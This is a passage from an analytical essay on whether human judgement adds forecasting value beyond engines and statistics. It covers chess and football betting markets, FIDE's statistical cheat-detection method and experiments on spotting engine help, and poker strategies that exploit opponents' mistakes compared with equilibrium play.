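This does not show how much of the difference came from human judgement. Whelan mentions injuries and match-ups that suit one team, but also says that bookmakers may model past results better than Elo does. Better statistics can improve predictions in chess too. Sismanis (2010), in *How I won the "Chess Ratings*, describes a system that won a contest to predict chess results more accurately than Elo. It used only past games, but took account of how many games each player had played, how recent they were and how strong the opponents had been. Odds that beat Elo might also do so because of better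 statistics.

The pandemic provides better evidence of judgement. When football resumed without crowds, statistical models had almost no earlier matches of that kind to learn from. Whelan found that bookmakers immediately cut their estimate of home advantage by about half, and that they were right to do so once enough matches had been played to check. The bookmakers were like a chess expert who knows that something about today's game is unusual.

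Tennis odds also seem to account for most of what rankings can predict. *Not feeling the buzz* (Clegg and Cartlidge, 2023) re-examined a claim that bookmakers underestimate players whose Wikipedia pages have had unusually many views. In women's matches from 2015 to 2018, page views and the gap between the players' world rankings both predicted a small part of the bookmakers' errors. After 2020, neither predicted them reliably.

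The original study had also reported returns of 17% and 29% from two betting strategies based on this. Most of the profit came from one bet on Polona Hercog. The dataset listed her odds as 5.50, but no other bookmaker offered more than 2.10. Without that bet, the strategies lost 7% and 6%. A chess study would have far fewer matches, so one such error could distort the results even more.

But a betting strategy can lose money even when the odds leave out available information, because a bettor has to know enough to overcome the margin. Hegarty and Whelan found a clear bias in tennis odds, yet their fitted line predicted a profit for only 94 of 111,976 bets, and none of those predictions was statistically reliable. A study of what experts add should therefore compare forecasts, as Whelan did, rather than only count winnings.

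### Prices during a game

In-play odds, which change as the game goes on, allow a direct test of whether people know more than the engine. The market price and the engine's evaluation at the same moment can both be compared with the final result to see which gave the better forecast. Odds set before the game don't allow this test because there is no position to evaluate yet.

The 2026 match had two positions where betting odds and engine evaluations might differ. In game 10, Gukesh sacrificed material for an attack and by move 25 had his largest advantage of the match. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026) describes how the advantage depended on finding the pawn move a4. He missed it, and the game was drawn. A bettor who doubted that he would find a4 should have given him a lower chance of winning than the evaluation suggested. In game 11, Sindarov had to defend a rook endgame that was a draw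 with best play, and he eventually made a mistake. These examples were easy to pick afterwards, so they don't show that bettors expected either mistake.

No study seems to have made this comparison for chess, but one has for football. Clegg, Song and Cartlidge (2026), in *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting*, compared several models with prices on Betfair, an exchange where customers bet against each other. Their main model estimates how long each team will take to score its next goal from the teams' strength and the shots so far. Every minute, it simulates the rest of the match 10,000 times from the current score and counts the wins, draws and losses. They trained it on 1,236 English Premier League matches and tested it on 280 later ones.

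| Forecast | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Model with strength estimated from past matches | 67.7% |
| Model with strength estimated from Betfair prices at kick-off | 68.5% |
| Betfair prices during the match | 69.5% |

The market was 1.8 points more accurate than the model that used no prices. Giving the model the kick-off prices closed 0.8 points of this gap, so bettors knew something useful about the teams beforehand. The remaining point comes from what happened during the match, such as things bettors saw that weren't in the model's data. The market also had a better ranked probability score, a relative of the Brier score for ordered results (0.1281 against 0.1325, where lower is better).

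Chess bettors may have less to add during a game than football bettors do. The football model uses only goals, shots and the clock, whereas a chess engine analyses the whole position better than any bettor can. The engine doesn't predict how the two players will handle the position, but a human-move model can do so in part.

### What would a chess study need?

For each game, a researcher would need the moves with clock times, the market prices with the exact time of each trade, and the result. The baseline forecast would be the same as for testing experts, except that it should use each player's rating, not just the gap between them, because draws are more common at some levels than others. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) takes this approach to classical games.

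Since most games between top players are drawn, the regression has to handle three results. One simple form is

chance of each result ∝ (baseline chance)^b × (market chance)^d,

after which the three numbers are rescaled to add up to 100%. If the best-fitting d is zero, the market adds nothing to the baseline. If b is zero and d is not, the price already includes everything useful in the baseline.

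The same regression works for odds set before the first move, with only the ratings in the baseline. If odds added as much to chess ratings as they did to Whelan's football ratings, a study of about 230 games would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If they added a tenth as much, the study would need about 2,300. A smaller effect is plausible because chess has no home crowd or changing line-up.

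In-play prices and engine evaluations have to be compared at exactly the same point in the game. A price from just after a blunder will look better than an evaluation from just before it, even if the bettors know nothing about chess. Nekrasov (2025), in *BETBY*, writes that organisers delay broadcasts to prevent cheating, which makes real-time betting nearly impossible. His company sells betting on games between engines as an alternative, so he has an interest in stressing the problem. Those games would be of no use here because engines don't make human mistakes.

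### Thin markets and bettors with engines

Even a perfectly timed price is informative only if enough people trade. In April 2026, Polymarket had a contract on whether one game of the Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger, would be drawn. Struct recorded 75 trades by 27 traders, worth about $2,000 in total. That averages roughly one trade per half-move in a 40-move game, but 17 of the 25 most recent trades put the chance of a draw at 97% or more. For much of the game, the current price may have been set before the last move was played.

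World championship games attract more money. Accrue's *World Chess Championship* shows $84,000 for game 10 of the previous match, between Gukesh and Ding Liren. By comparison, people traded $19 billion on the 2026 football World Cup through Kalshi and Polymarket, according to Armani's *Prediction markets are the real winners of the World Cup* (2026).

The conversion from prices to probabilities may also change during a game. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 23 million sports trades on Kalshi and found that prices matched actual frequencies well in the middle of a contract's life but much less well shortly before it ended. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which covers 353 million trades, found that the match also depends on the subject and on how much people trade. A correction estimated from busy football markets may therefore be wrong for a quiet chess market.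 Researchers should fit the correction to chess prices, separately for different stages of the game.

The hardest problem is that bettors use engines. PillarLab, which sells betting analysis, describes a method of looking for gaps between an engine-based winning chance and the live odds. If enough people bet this way, the price will move towards the engine's number, and any human judgement in it will become harder to detect. The regression allows for this because a price that only repeats the baseline adds no information. But any information the price does add could still come from a better program that some bettors use.

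Comparing the odds before and after moments when the engine evaluation stays the same would help separate these explanations. In game 10, Gukesh thought for more than 20 minutes about his tenth move. If the odds move during such a pause and the new odds forecast the result better than the old ones, bettors may be learning from the player's hesitation. The baseline would have to include thinking time, since a program can use that too.

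### Go and poker staking

The test would be simpler in Go, where draws are very rare. The baseline would combine the players' ratings, the score lead, and KataGo's win rate refitted to human results. Refitting is needed because a market could beat the raw win rate merely by staying closer to 50%.

Poker has a different kind of price, which comes from staking. Backers pay part of a player's entry fee in return for the same share of any prize. A player who enters a $1,000 tournament might sell 10% for $120, which is 1.2 times its face value. The backers break even only if the player wins back at least $1,200 per entry on average. Paying this price suggests that they expect at least that much, unless they are friends of the player or enjoy having a stake.

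A solver cannot forecast how much a particular player will win against a particular field, because it calculates what a hand is worth in equilibrium. A study could test whether the staking price predicts winnings better than the natural baseline, the player's past results in similar tournaments. It would need many entries per player, because a few large prizes make up most of a tournament player's winnings.

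## Can experts tell when a player is getting engine help?

Fair-play researchers can test a player's suspicion that an opponent is secretly getting engine help like any other forecast, by checking whether it improves on a statistical baseline. In the experiments so far, people recognised engine help only somewhat more often than they would have by guessing. None of these experiments appears to have tested whether people's suspicions add information to a statistical analysis of the same games.

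### From engine matches to a z-score

The World Chess Federation (FIDE) accepts only one statistical method for judging whether someone cheated, according to its *Fair Play Regulations* (2024). Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and International Master, developed the method. He describes its two stages in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (2025).

The screening stage covers every player in a tournament. An engine analyses each game with fixed settings, normally from move 9 to move 60. A program then calculates how often each player chose the engine's top move and how many centipawns their moves lost on average, and compares both figures with what is normal for the player's rating. The expected rate of matching Stockfish 16's top move rises only from 39% at a rating of 1400 to about 50% at around 2100 and 61% at 2800.

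The program converts the results to an index on which 50 is normal for the player's rating and every 5 points is one standard deviation. About one honest player in 750 would reach 65 by chance, and about one in 30,000 would reach 70. FIDE events with prizes produce nearly 100,000 player results a year, so about three honest players a year should exceed 70. In 2023, a player rated in the 1400s reached 75 in a tournament while scoring only 4 points out of 9. Regan therefore uses the index only to decide whom to look at more closely.

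The full test takes hours of analysis per game. It estimates how likely a player with the given rating was to choose each legal move in the positions that actually came up. In simplified form, the formula that Regan (2026), in *Doing Science Faithfully*, presents is

probability of a move = p^E,

where p is the probability of the engine's first choice. The exponent E is 1 for that move and increases with the value a move gives away, more steeply for stronger players. Suppose a position has three legal moves, with exponents of 1, 2 and 4 for a strong player. For the probabilities to add up to 100%, they have to be 57%, 32% and 11%. If a weaker player's exponents are 1, 1.4 and 2, the probabilities are 46%, 33% and 21%.

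Adding up the probabilities of the engine's first choices gives the expected number of matches. The test then calculates

z = (actual matches − expected matches) / standard deviation.

Suppose a player rated 2100 matches the engine on 65 moves out of 100. The average for that rating is 50, so z is 3. But if the best move was obvious in 40 of the positions, where such a player finds it 95% of the time, and the player finds it 40% of the time in the other 60, the expected number of matches is 62 and z is only 0.7. Regan writes that such a drop is the most common outcome when a player with a high screening score goes through the full test. The final z-score also accounts for moves as good as the engine's first choice and for how much value the player's other moves lost.

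Regan's model describes a position only by the engine's values for each move at different search depths. A human-move model could provide another baseline for normal play, because it can also predict which of two equally good moves looks more natural to people.

### Why the threshold depends on where people play

If a player's z-score is above 5.00 in person or 4.25 online, FIDE presumes that the player cheated, and the player has to rebut the presumption. A z-score of 2.50 or more can support other evidence of cheating.

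The thresholds are so high partly because cheating is rare. Regan explains this with a medical test that is 99.9% accurate, for a cancer that affects one person in 10,000. If 10,000 people take the test, it detects the one who is ill and gives about ten false alarms, so a person who tests positive has only a 1 in 11 chance of having the cancer. One in 10,000 is also a common estimate of the cheating rate in games played in person. Online, Regan puts the rate closer to one in 50. At that rate, an equally accurate test of 10,000 online players would detect 200 cheats and give about ten false alarms, so about 95% of the positive results would be correct.

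The table extends this calculation to FIDE's thresholds.

| Test result | Honest players who get it by chance | Chance of cheating, in person | Chance of cheating, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| z of 2.50 or more | 1 in 161 | 1.6% | 77% |
| Positive on a test that is 99.9% accurate | 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 95% |
| z of 4.25 or more | 1 in 94,000 | 90% | 99.9% |
| z of 5.00 or more | 1 in 3.5 million | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

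These figures assume that every cheat gets such a result, which is too optimistic. If only one in ten does, the chance that an in-person player cheated falls to 48% at a z-score of 4.25 but is still 97% at 5.00.

The cheating rates are rough estimates. In his 2026 slides, Regan gives ranges of one in 5,000 to 10,000 in person and one in 50 to 200 online. If the online rate is one in 200, the 77% in the table falls to 45%. This uncertainty matters little at the highest thresholds, but it matters a lot when the statistics only support other evidence.

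### What human evidence do FIDE's rules allow?

Investigators consider physical evidence and witness accounts along with the statistics, and they can ask grandmasters for an opinion. For online games, FIDE can find that someone cheated even when the statistics are insufficient, if there is additional evidence such as video, expert opinion or suspicious circumstances. At in-person events, the evidence is sometimes so clear that arbiters can disqualify a player at once and use the statistics only for confirmation.

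FIDE treats a cheating complaint as manifestly unfounded if it is based only on the unsupported assumption that a player is stronger than their rating suggests. Players can still report a suspicion privately to an arbiter during a tournament.

In the table, a z-score of 2.50 in person means a 1.6% chance of cheating. To raise that to 99%, the other evidence would have to be about 6,000 times as likely if the player is cheating as if the player is honest. A hidden phone running an engine might meet that standard. Online, a factor of about 30 would be enough for the same z-score.

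Accusers often support their complaints with engine analysis they ran at home, and Regan describes two ways this analysis misleads. An engine's preferred move changes as it searches, so an accuser who counts a match whenever the played move is at the top, at any point in the search, will count too many matches. Accusers may also select a run of moves after noticing that it matches the engine well.

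Judging a player by their fast moves alone would be just as misleading. Regan analysed games by players rated 2000 to 2200 at the 2024 World Senior Team Championship and calculated the rating that would normally go with the quality of their moves. It was 3235, far above any human rating, for moves that took at most 10 seconds, and 1460 for moves that took 5 to 10 minutes. The likely reason is that players stop to think when they are unsure, which also explains Anderson and colleagues' blunder rates.

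### How often do people catch cheats?

David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist, and his student Jordan von Hippel ran two experiments on how well people can spot cheats. Smerdon reported the results in an interview, and they don't seem to have been published in a paper yet.

Von Hippel's *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters* describes an online tournament in which eight players, rated up to 2300, played each other twice without knowing who their opponents were. Before each game, the researchers told some players that they would be cheats in that round. The researchers then sent these players Stockfish's best move at moments the researchers judged critical, and the players were free to ignore it.

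After the tournament, players could accuse their opponents of cheating. They gained one point for a correct accusation and lost one for a wrong one, so accusing someone raised their expected score if they were more than 50% sure. Cheats lost 1.5 points if their opponent accused them. The researchers paid everyone according to their final score, which gave players a reason to detect cheats and to avoid detection.

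PedroPinhata reports in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* that the accusations were right 69% of the time. This figure is uncertain because the tournament had only 56 games. Even if players had made accusations in half of their 112 opportunities, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points.

The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made, whether or not the opponent had cheated. Neither the number of engine moves the opponent played nor the rating gap made a difference. Smerdon suspects that people blame their own bad play on someone else. An accusation that mostly reflects the accuser's mistakes adds little information about the opponent.

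For the second experiment, the researchers used 72 of the 112 records, each showing one game from one player's side, in an online survey. Cheating had occurred in about half of the 72. Each participant judged seven games and could see the moves, the approximate ratings, the time spent on each move and the engine's evaluations. They could also analyse the games with their own engine.

More than 4,000 people completed the survey and verified their ratings. On average, they were right about 54% of the time. Stronger players did better, but years of experience mattered more. Even players with over ten years' experience were right only 58% of the time. Fabiano Caruana, one of the best players in the world, got three out of seven right. That is weak evidence of his ability, because someone who is right 58% of the time will get three or fewer about a third of the time.

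The average score could be low even if a few people were exceptionally good at detecting engine help. When von Hippel described the survey, more than 10,000 people had tried it and 45 had a perfect score. Guessing alone would produce about 31 perfect scores among 4,000 people and 78 among 10,000, so the 45 perfect scores are not evidence of special talent.

Participants got 54% of some 28,000 answers right, so they almost certainly did better than chance on these particular games. It is less clear that they would on others. If the share of right answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across the 72 records, for example, the average would have a standard error of 2.4 points and be only 1.7 standard errors above chance.

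### What makes strong players suspicious?

Sánchez García and Laiz Ibáñez, in *Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)*, give preliminary results from an experiment with stronger players. They paired 24 players rated 2100 to 2500 for two-game online matches and interviewed them afterwards. Some had no help, some could use an engine throughout and some could ask for help three times.

Players could not reliably tell whether their opponent had used an engine. They became suspicious when something broke their expectations, such as a strange move, uneven play or erratic use of time. Only one player without engine help suspected their opponent, while players who had an engine were more suspicious, even of opponents who had none.

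The unaided players had good reason not to suspect anything, because they assumed that everyone in a scientific experiment was playing under the same conditions. The study is therefore a poor measure of how often strong players catch cheats when looking for them. But it shows how much suspicion depends on what people expect, because the players with engines reasoned from their own situation rather than from the moves.

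### Can players tell a person from a machine?

Recognising an opponent that is an engine for the whole game should be easier than noticing occasional engine help. In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) had 24 players each play eight blitz games, two against each of four opponents: a person, a version of Maia trained on players rated around 1100, a weakened Stockfish and Stockfish at full strength. The opponent always moved after about 10 seconds, so players couldn't identify it by its speed. After each game, the players said whether they had faced a human or an engine.

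| Opponent | Judged human | Judged engine |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 34 | 14 |
| Maia | 33 | 15 |
| Weakened Stockfish | 18 | 30 |
| Full-strength Stockfish | 12 | 36 |

The participants were right in 60% of the 192 games. They judged Maia to be human almost exactly as often as the real person. Some saw a blunder as a human error, while others saw the same blunder as an engine playing below its strength.

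The participants were not experts. Their Lichess blitz ratings averaged 1564 and ranged widely. Stronger participants recognised full-strength Stockfish more often but were also fooled by Maia more often, though neither tendency was statistically significant. The human opponent was rated only about 1136, so some participants may have called strong opponents engines and weak ones human. That rule would fail against a cheat who copies moves from a model that imitates human play, set a few hundred points above the cheat's own rating.

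### How much is a suspicion worth?

The results of these experiments can be put on the same scale as the statistical evidence. In Eisma and colleagues' study, people judged full-strength Stockfish to be an engine 75% of the time and mistook the real person for an engine 29% of the time. A verdict of "engine" was therefore 2.6 times as likely when the opponent was Stockfish as when it was a person. If one online player in 50 is cheating, such a verdict raises the chance that an opponent is cheating from 2% to 5%.

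| Who is suspicious | Strength of the evidence | A 2% chance of cheating becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Average survey participant | 1.2 times | 2.3% |
| Survey participant with over ten years' experience | 1.4 times | 2.7% |
| Opponent in Smerdon and von Hippel's tournament | 2.2 times | 4.3% |
| Opponent of full-strength Stockfish | 2.6 times | 5.0% |

The calculation assumes that people in the survey were right equally often about honest and assisted play. It also assumes that half of the opponents in the tournament were cheating, which fits Smerdon's remark that 50% would be chance.

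None of these figures is close to the factor of 30 that would turn an online z-score of 2.50 into near certainty. In principle, 11 experienced players who agreed could provide it, since 1.38 to the 11th power is about 35. But this works only if their errors are independent, which is unlikely when they look at the same moves and the same evaluation graph.

### Kramnik's suspicions and the statistical review

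Since late 2023, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik has published statistics on players whose online results he considers suspicious. He questioned one run in which Nakamura scored 45.5 points from 46 blitz games. Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, put the chance that Nakamura had not cheated at 99.6%. They wrote that Kramnik had committed the prosecutor's fallacy by treating the small probability that an honest player would have such a streak as the probability that the player is honest. They also criticised Nakamura's reply, which accused Kramnik of cherry-picking. Their figure depends partly on expert judgement, because they took the initial probability of cheating from an assessment by another former world champion, Viswanathan Anand.

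How suspicious a winning streak is depends heavily on how many games the player has played. Suppose a top player wins 90% of their online games against much weaker opponents. The chance of winning 46 games in a row from a given starting point is 0.9^46, or about 1 in 127. But over 10,000 games, the player should have about eight winning streaks at least that long.

Kramnik's wider campaign led to disciplinary proceedings, which ended in July 2026 with FIDE's decision in *Case no. 12/2025*. Regan, Smerdon and a third expert, Sonas, reviewed Kramnik's claims for the investigation and agreed that Nakamura's streaks were consistent with normal human play. Smerdon applied Kramnik's own parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found only normal statistical variation. Regan tested the games that Nakamura and the late Daniel Naroditsky had played in the site's weekly event for titled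 players, and found no evidence of cheating.

Kramnik replied that the experts had misrepresented his method. He said he looks for streaks in which players do better than expected, not for winning streaks. He also said that what matters is how an analyst applies measures such as accuracy. He called his posts requests for an investigation rather than accusations, and he accused the experts of bias. He said he had offered his analysis for independent review, but he refused to answer the investigators' questions because he thought they had no jurisdiction.

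The three-member disciplinary panel decided that the review had not definitively proved Kramnik's method unreliable, because he had never fully disclosed it and the experts had only fragments. It still found him guilty of several offences. All three members found him guilty of bullying, and a majority also found that he had made reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations, because he had publicly linked named players to cheating using a method that nobody had validated.

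The panel's chairman disagreed with the majority, arguing that publishing statistics is not an accusation and that other elite players' concerns gave Kramnik reasonable grounds for suspicion. The panel banned Kramnik from FIDE competitions for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered 12 months of unpaid service to chess. Kramnik appealed a week later, alleging repeated procedural violations (Алешин, 2026, *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ*).

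The expert review is more relevant here than the ruling, which is about Kramnik's conduct. The review did not support his suspicions in the games it covered, but one case cannot show how reliable elite players are in general. A fair test of his judgement would require him to state his criteria in full and apply them to games where someone else knows who cheated, such as those from Smerdon and von Hippel's tournament.

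### Do people notice help that is too rare for statistics?

Tests of move quality are weak when a cheat uses an engine only occasionally. Suppose a player gets help on 5% of their moves, in positions where they would have found the engine's first choice 40% of the time without it. Over 100 moves, the help adds an average of three moves that match the engine's first choice. The standard deviation of the number of matching moves is five, so the z-score rises by only 0.6.

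The average z-score grows with the square root of the number of moves, so it would reach 2.50 after about 1,700 moves and 5.00 after about 6,900. If each game lasts 40 moves and the analysis starts at move 9, that is 54 and 217 games. A cheat who got help in one important tournament would easily escape detection.

Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, point out that counting how many moves match the engine's ignores when the good moves occurred. Better statistics may recover some of that information. Honest players usually make more mistakes when positions become difficult, while someone who consults an engine at those moments plays better. Turk and Polson test for this pattern, but in their simulations this test too had a negligible chance of detecting subtle help.

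Strong players might also notice such a pattern. Uneven play was one of the things that made people suspicious in Sánchez García and Laiz Ibáñez's experiment. Cheating may even make the unevenness more visible. Smerdon found that the cheats in his tournament played worse than usual on the moves they had to find themselves, apparently because they felt distracted and guilty. This would also lower the total number of their moves that match the engine's, which makes them harder for a conventional test to detect.

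Smerdon and von Hippel's games are a good test of whether people fill this gap, because players got help only at critical moments. Based on the 69% and 54%, people seem to notice something, but not much. We don't yet know whether a program would miss what they notice.

A follow-up study could test this without any new games. A researcher would calculate a z-score for each of the 72 records in the survey, then check whether adding the share of participants who suspected cheating improves a forecast based on the z-scores. Each record has about 390 verdicts. If people's errors were independent, the majority would be right about 94% of the time, even though each person is right only 54% of the time. Shared errors will lower the real figure, but the crowd could still be more useful than any single expert. With 72 records, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.33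 between the crowd's suspicion and the cheating that the z-scores do not explain.

The baseline should also include a model that predicts human moves, since it may already capture an expert's judgment that "no human would play this". Experts are more likely to add something by observing what the move record omits, such as a player leaving the board before every difficult decision.

### Go and online poker

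The best-known inhuman-looking move in Go is move 37 in one of AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how AI is upholding integrity in chess* (2022) describes such a move as evidence of machine help but not proof.

One very unlikely move is weaker evidence of engine help than it seems, because most positions in Go have many such moves. If together they had a 1% chance of being played on each turn, a player who makes 100 moves in a game would play about one of them per game. A good test has to combine many moves, as in chess, and check whether the unlikely ones are also the ones an engine recommends. KataGo's human-imitation network could supply the probabilities, and KataGo's score lead estimates could supply the value of each move.

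In online poker, a single decision reveals even less, because an equilibrium strategy often mixes several actions with the same hand. Suppose a solver bets a type of hand 30% of the time and ordinary players bet it 50% of the time. Someone who copies the solver would need to play about 160 such hands before the difference from ordinary players reached five standard deviations. Honest players who have memorised the solver's strategy would also bet close to 30% of the time. Opponents would struggle to notice any of this because they see only the cards that players reveal at the end of a hand, while the poker site records every card.

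## When does knowing the opponent beat error-free play?

Knowing how people play can also help to beat them. A player who makes no mistakes can avoid losing without knowing anything about the opponent, but may win much less than someone who knows the opponent's mistakes. Poker is the best game for measuring this difference, because in small versions of the game a program can calculate both the equilibrium strategy and the most profitable reply to a particular opponent.

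### A call on the last round

Equilibrium play in two-player poker does not lose on average if the players alternate seats. Lisý (2021) notes that programs which approximate an equilibrium can beat human experts, but usually win only slightly against weak opponents.

The earlier example of a 100-chip bet into a 100-chip pot shows why. If the player's hand beats only a bluff, and a share b of the opponent's bets are bluffs, then

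expected value of a call = 200b − 100(1 − b) = 300b − 100.

As before, calling breaks even when a third of the bets are bluffs. In equilibrium, the player calls half the time. A bluff then wins 100 chips as often as it loses 100, so the opponent gains nothing by bluffing more or less.

| Share of bets that are bluffs | Always call | Call half the time | Always fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +50 | +25 | 0 |
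| 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −40 | −20 | 0 |

If half of an opponent's bets are bluffs, a player who knows this earns 25 chips more per bet than one who sticks to the equilibrium strategy. But if the player wrongly expects that many bluffs and always calls when only 20% of the bets are bluffs, they lose 20 chips more per bet than the equilibrium player.

The table leaves out the hands in which the opponent doesn't bet, so the −20 in the middle column doesn't contradict the guarantee. Suppose the opponent has an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one otherwise, always bets the unbeatable hands, and sometimes bluffs with the worthless ones. When the opponent gives up a worthless hand, the player wins the 100 chips in the pot. Over all hands, calling half the time then earns 25 chips on average, whether the opponent bluffs with every worthless hand or with none. Always calling earns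 50 chips on average against an opponent who always bluffs, but nothing against one who never does. Equilibrium play is safe here because it earns the same amount at any bluffing rate, but this also means it cannot earn more when the opponent bluffs too often or too rarely.

Beating the solver is too low a standard for a professional's judgement, because a simple statistic about players in general may beat it too. Suppose half of a player's opponents bluff with 50% of their bets and half with 20%, and the player correctly identifies the type with probability a. Calling the first type and folding to the second earns 45a − 20 chips per bet. The equilibrium strategy of calling half the time earns 2.5, so the player's read beats it if it is right more than half the time. But these opponents bluff 35% of the time on average, which is slightly too often, so always calling earns 5. To beat that,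 the read has to be right more than 56% of the time.

### Limiting the cost of a wrong read

A best response, the most profitable strategy against a model of an opponent, can lose heavily against anyone else. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured this with eight programs for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They typically recorded 5 million hands of a program's play, counted how often it took each action in each kind of situation, and computed a best response to those frequencies. One of the programs, A60, was a failed experiment with large weaknesses.

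Their alternative, the restricted Nash response, allows for errors in the model. They compute it by finding an equilibrium of a modified game in which the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever is worst for the player. The result ranges from ordinary equilibrium play when p is 0 to a full best response to the model when p is 1. Johanson and colleagues proved that no other strategy with an equal or smaller worst-case loss wins more from the modelled opponent.

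The table shows average winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. Folding every hand loses 750.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Against a near-equilibrium program | Average against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium | +93 | 0 | +56 |
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −620 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | +582 | −45 | +78 |

The best response to the poker program A60 won 23 times as much from A60 as near-equilibrium play did, but it lost to all the other programs. Against one very weak program it lost 701 millibets per hand, almost as much as if it had folded every hand. The restricted response won about a quarter as much from A60 as the best response did, but avoided most of the risk of heavy losses to other programs.

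A different approach risks only what the opponent has already given away. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) bases it on gifts, which are mistakes that lose chips even against an equilibrium strategy, such as folding an unbeatable hand. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes one version, in which the program keeps a running total of the gifts it has received. It plays the best response to its model of the opponent only when the worst-case expected loss is no larger than that total, and otherwise plays an equilibrium strategy. The total counts expected value rather than chips won, so a run of good cards does not give the program more to risk. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that exploitation without any risk to the equilibrium guarantee was impossible, but then disproved it.

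The method misses some mistakes that a player could exploit. In the calling example, an opponent who bluffs too often loses nothing against a player who calls half the time, so those bluffs do not count as gifts or add to the total. The method also needs an exact equilibrium, which nobody has for full no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini adapted it to approximate strategies by guaranteeing only the worst-case result of the program's starting strategy.

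### Libratus, Pluribus and the programs since

Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, according to Jeary and Turrini, so Libratus had to approximate. Its developers, Brown and Sandholm, describe their technique in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017). The technique starts with a rough strategy for the whole game and improves it by solving smaller parts separately. Libratus was designed to get as close to equilibrium as possible, not to exploit the four specialists it beat in 2017. Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents in 2019 either.

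Professionals lost to programs that did not try to read them. These losses are strong evidence that near-error-free play is valuable, but they reveal little about how well professionals read people, because a near-equilibrium program has few habits to discover. The matches also do not show how much more the programs could have won by exploiting the professionals' mistakes.

Some recent programs try to exploit their opponents' weaknesses. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained one on a varied set of weak opponents and let it use the record of previous hands. It learned to exploit such opponents, including kinds absent from its training, and did no worse against equilibrium play. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, combined a restricted response with a fixed limit on losses. Their program counts how often the opponent takes each action, and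 treats a frequency as a weakness only when it differs from equilibrium by more than chance would explain, plus a safety margin. It then computes a reply and exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and plays the reply only if that amount is within the limit.

Li and Huang tested the program on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, against 24 scripted opponents. By the end of 800 hands, it was winning 0.21 chips per hand more than equilibrium play, about 18% of what a player with perfect knowledge of the opponents would have gained. Its worst-case loss stayed within the limit of 0.15. A version without the limit lost 1.79 chips per hand against an opponent that recomputed its best reply whenever the program changed strategy.

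No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a program of this kind exploiting people. In *Game Arena* (2026), language models play poker against other models. Their instructions, which professional players helped write, are to follow equilibrium by default and deviate only to exploit an opponent.

### How many hands does a read take?

Programs learn slowly when an opponent's mistakes are small and spread over many decisions, a pattern that Li and Huang say is natural in human play. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time and the equilibrium frequency is 10%, their program needs about 1,000 observations of that kind of situation to confirm the difference, but it gets only tens in 800 hands. Of 12 opponents with such mistakes, it had begun to exploit one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

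Hidden cards make it harder to learn an opponent's habits. A chess program can record every move a player makes in a position, but a poker player who folds to a bet never learns whether it was a bluff. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) explains that this makes it impossible to keep simple counts for each of the opponent's decisions. *Game Arena* avoids the problem by revealing both players' cards after every hand.

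Professionals may have an advantage over programs when playing a stranger, because they can use their experience of similar players, the stranger's comments and how long the stranger hesitates. But a program can also start from how players typically play. Chess models that need only a few games to model an individual player work this way, and a poker model fitted to many players' hand histories could do the same. The expert's advantage would then be limited to information that the hand histories leave out.

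### Have professionals shown that their reads are better?

Many professionals believe that reads of an opponent should override the solver's recommendation. In *want to win in theory or in real life*, the poker professional Phil Galfond criticises players who check their lost hands with a solver and are satisfied when their play matches its recommendation, even though evidence about the opponent pointed to a different play. The calling example supports him in principle. But his view is still a belief about good play, and no study appears to have compared professionals' reads with a model fitted to the same opponents' hands.

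Poker players can already combine what they know about an opponent with a solver's calculations. Solvers offer a feature called nodelocking, in which the user enters a mistake that the opponent makes and the solver computes the best reply. Pitt (2026), in *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver*, reports that one popular solver now also lets users build profiles of opponents and train against them. The person only has to supply an estimate of what the opponent does, and that estimate could just as well come from a database.

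Winnings are a poor way to settle the question. Johanson and colleagues calculate that a player who is better by 0.01 small bets per hand would need more than a million hands to be 95% certain of having won overall. At 200 hands an hour, that is more than 5,000 hours of play. *Game Arena* reduces the luck by playing each sequence of 100 hands twice, with seats and cards swapped, so that both sides get the same good and bad hands. Even then, winnings depend on everything a player does well or badly, including reading the opponent.

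Scoring the reads directly is much faster. A professional could mark each final bet as a likely or unlikely bluff before seeing the cards. If the bets split evenly between the two groups, and 50% of the likely bluffs and 20% of the unlikely ones turn out to be bluffs, about 80 bets give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 40% and 30%, the same chance requires about 710 bets. As in the matching tests described earlier, the marks would have to separate bluffs from strong hands among bets that have the same chance of being a bluff under the fitted model. The researcher would also need the opponent's cards from every hand, because called bets are not a random sample. Online poker sites have these records.

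### Chess with a piece missing

Top-level chess offers less to exploit from a level position, because good moves are hard to punish and most games between the best players are drawn. But an engine that starts without a piece would lose if both sides played without error, so to win it has to choose moves that people answer badly.

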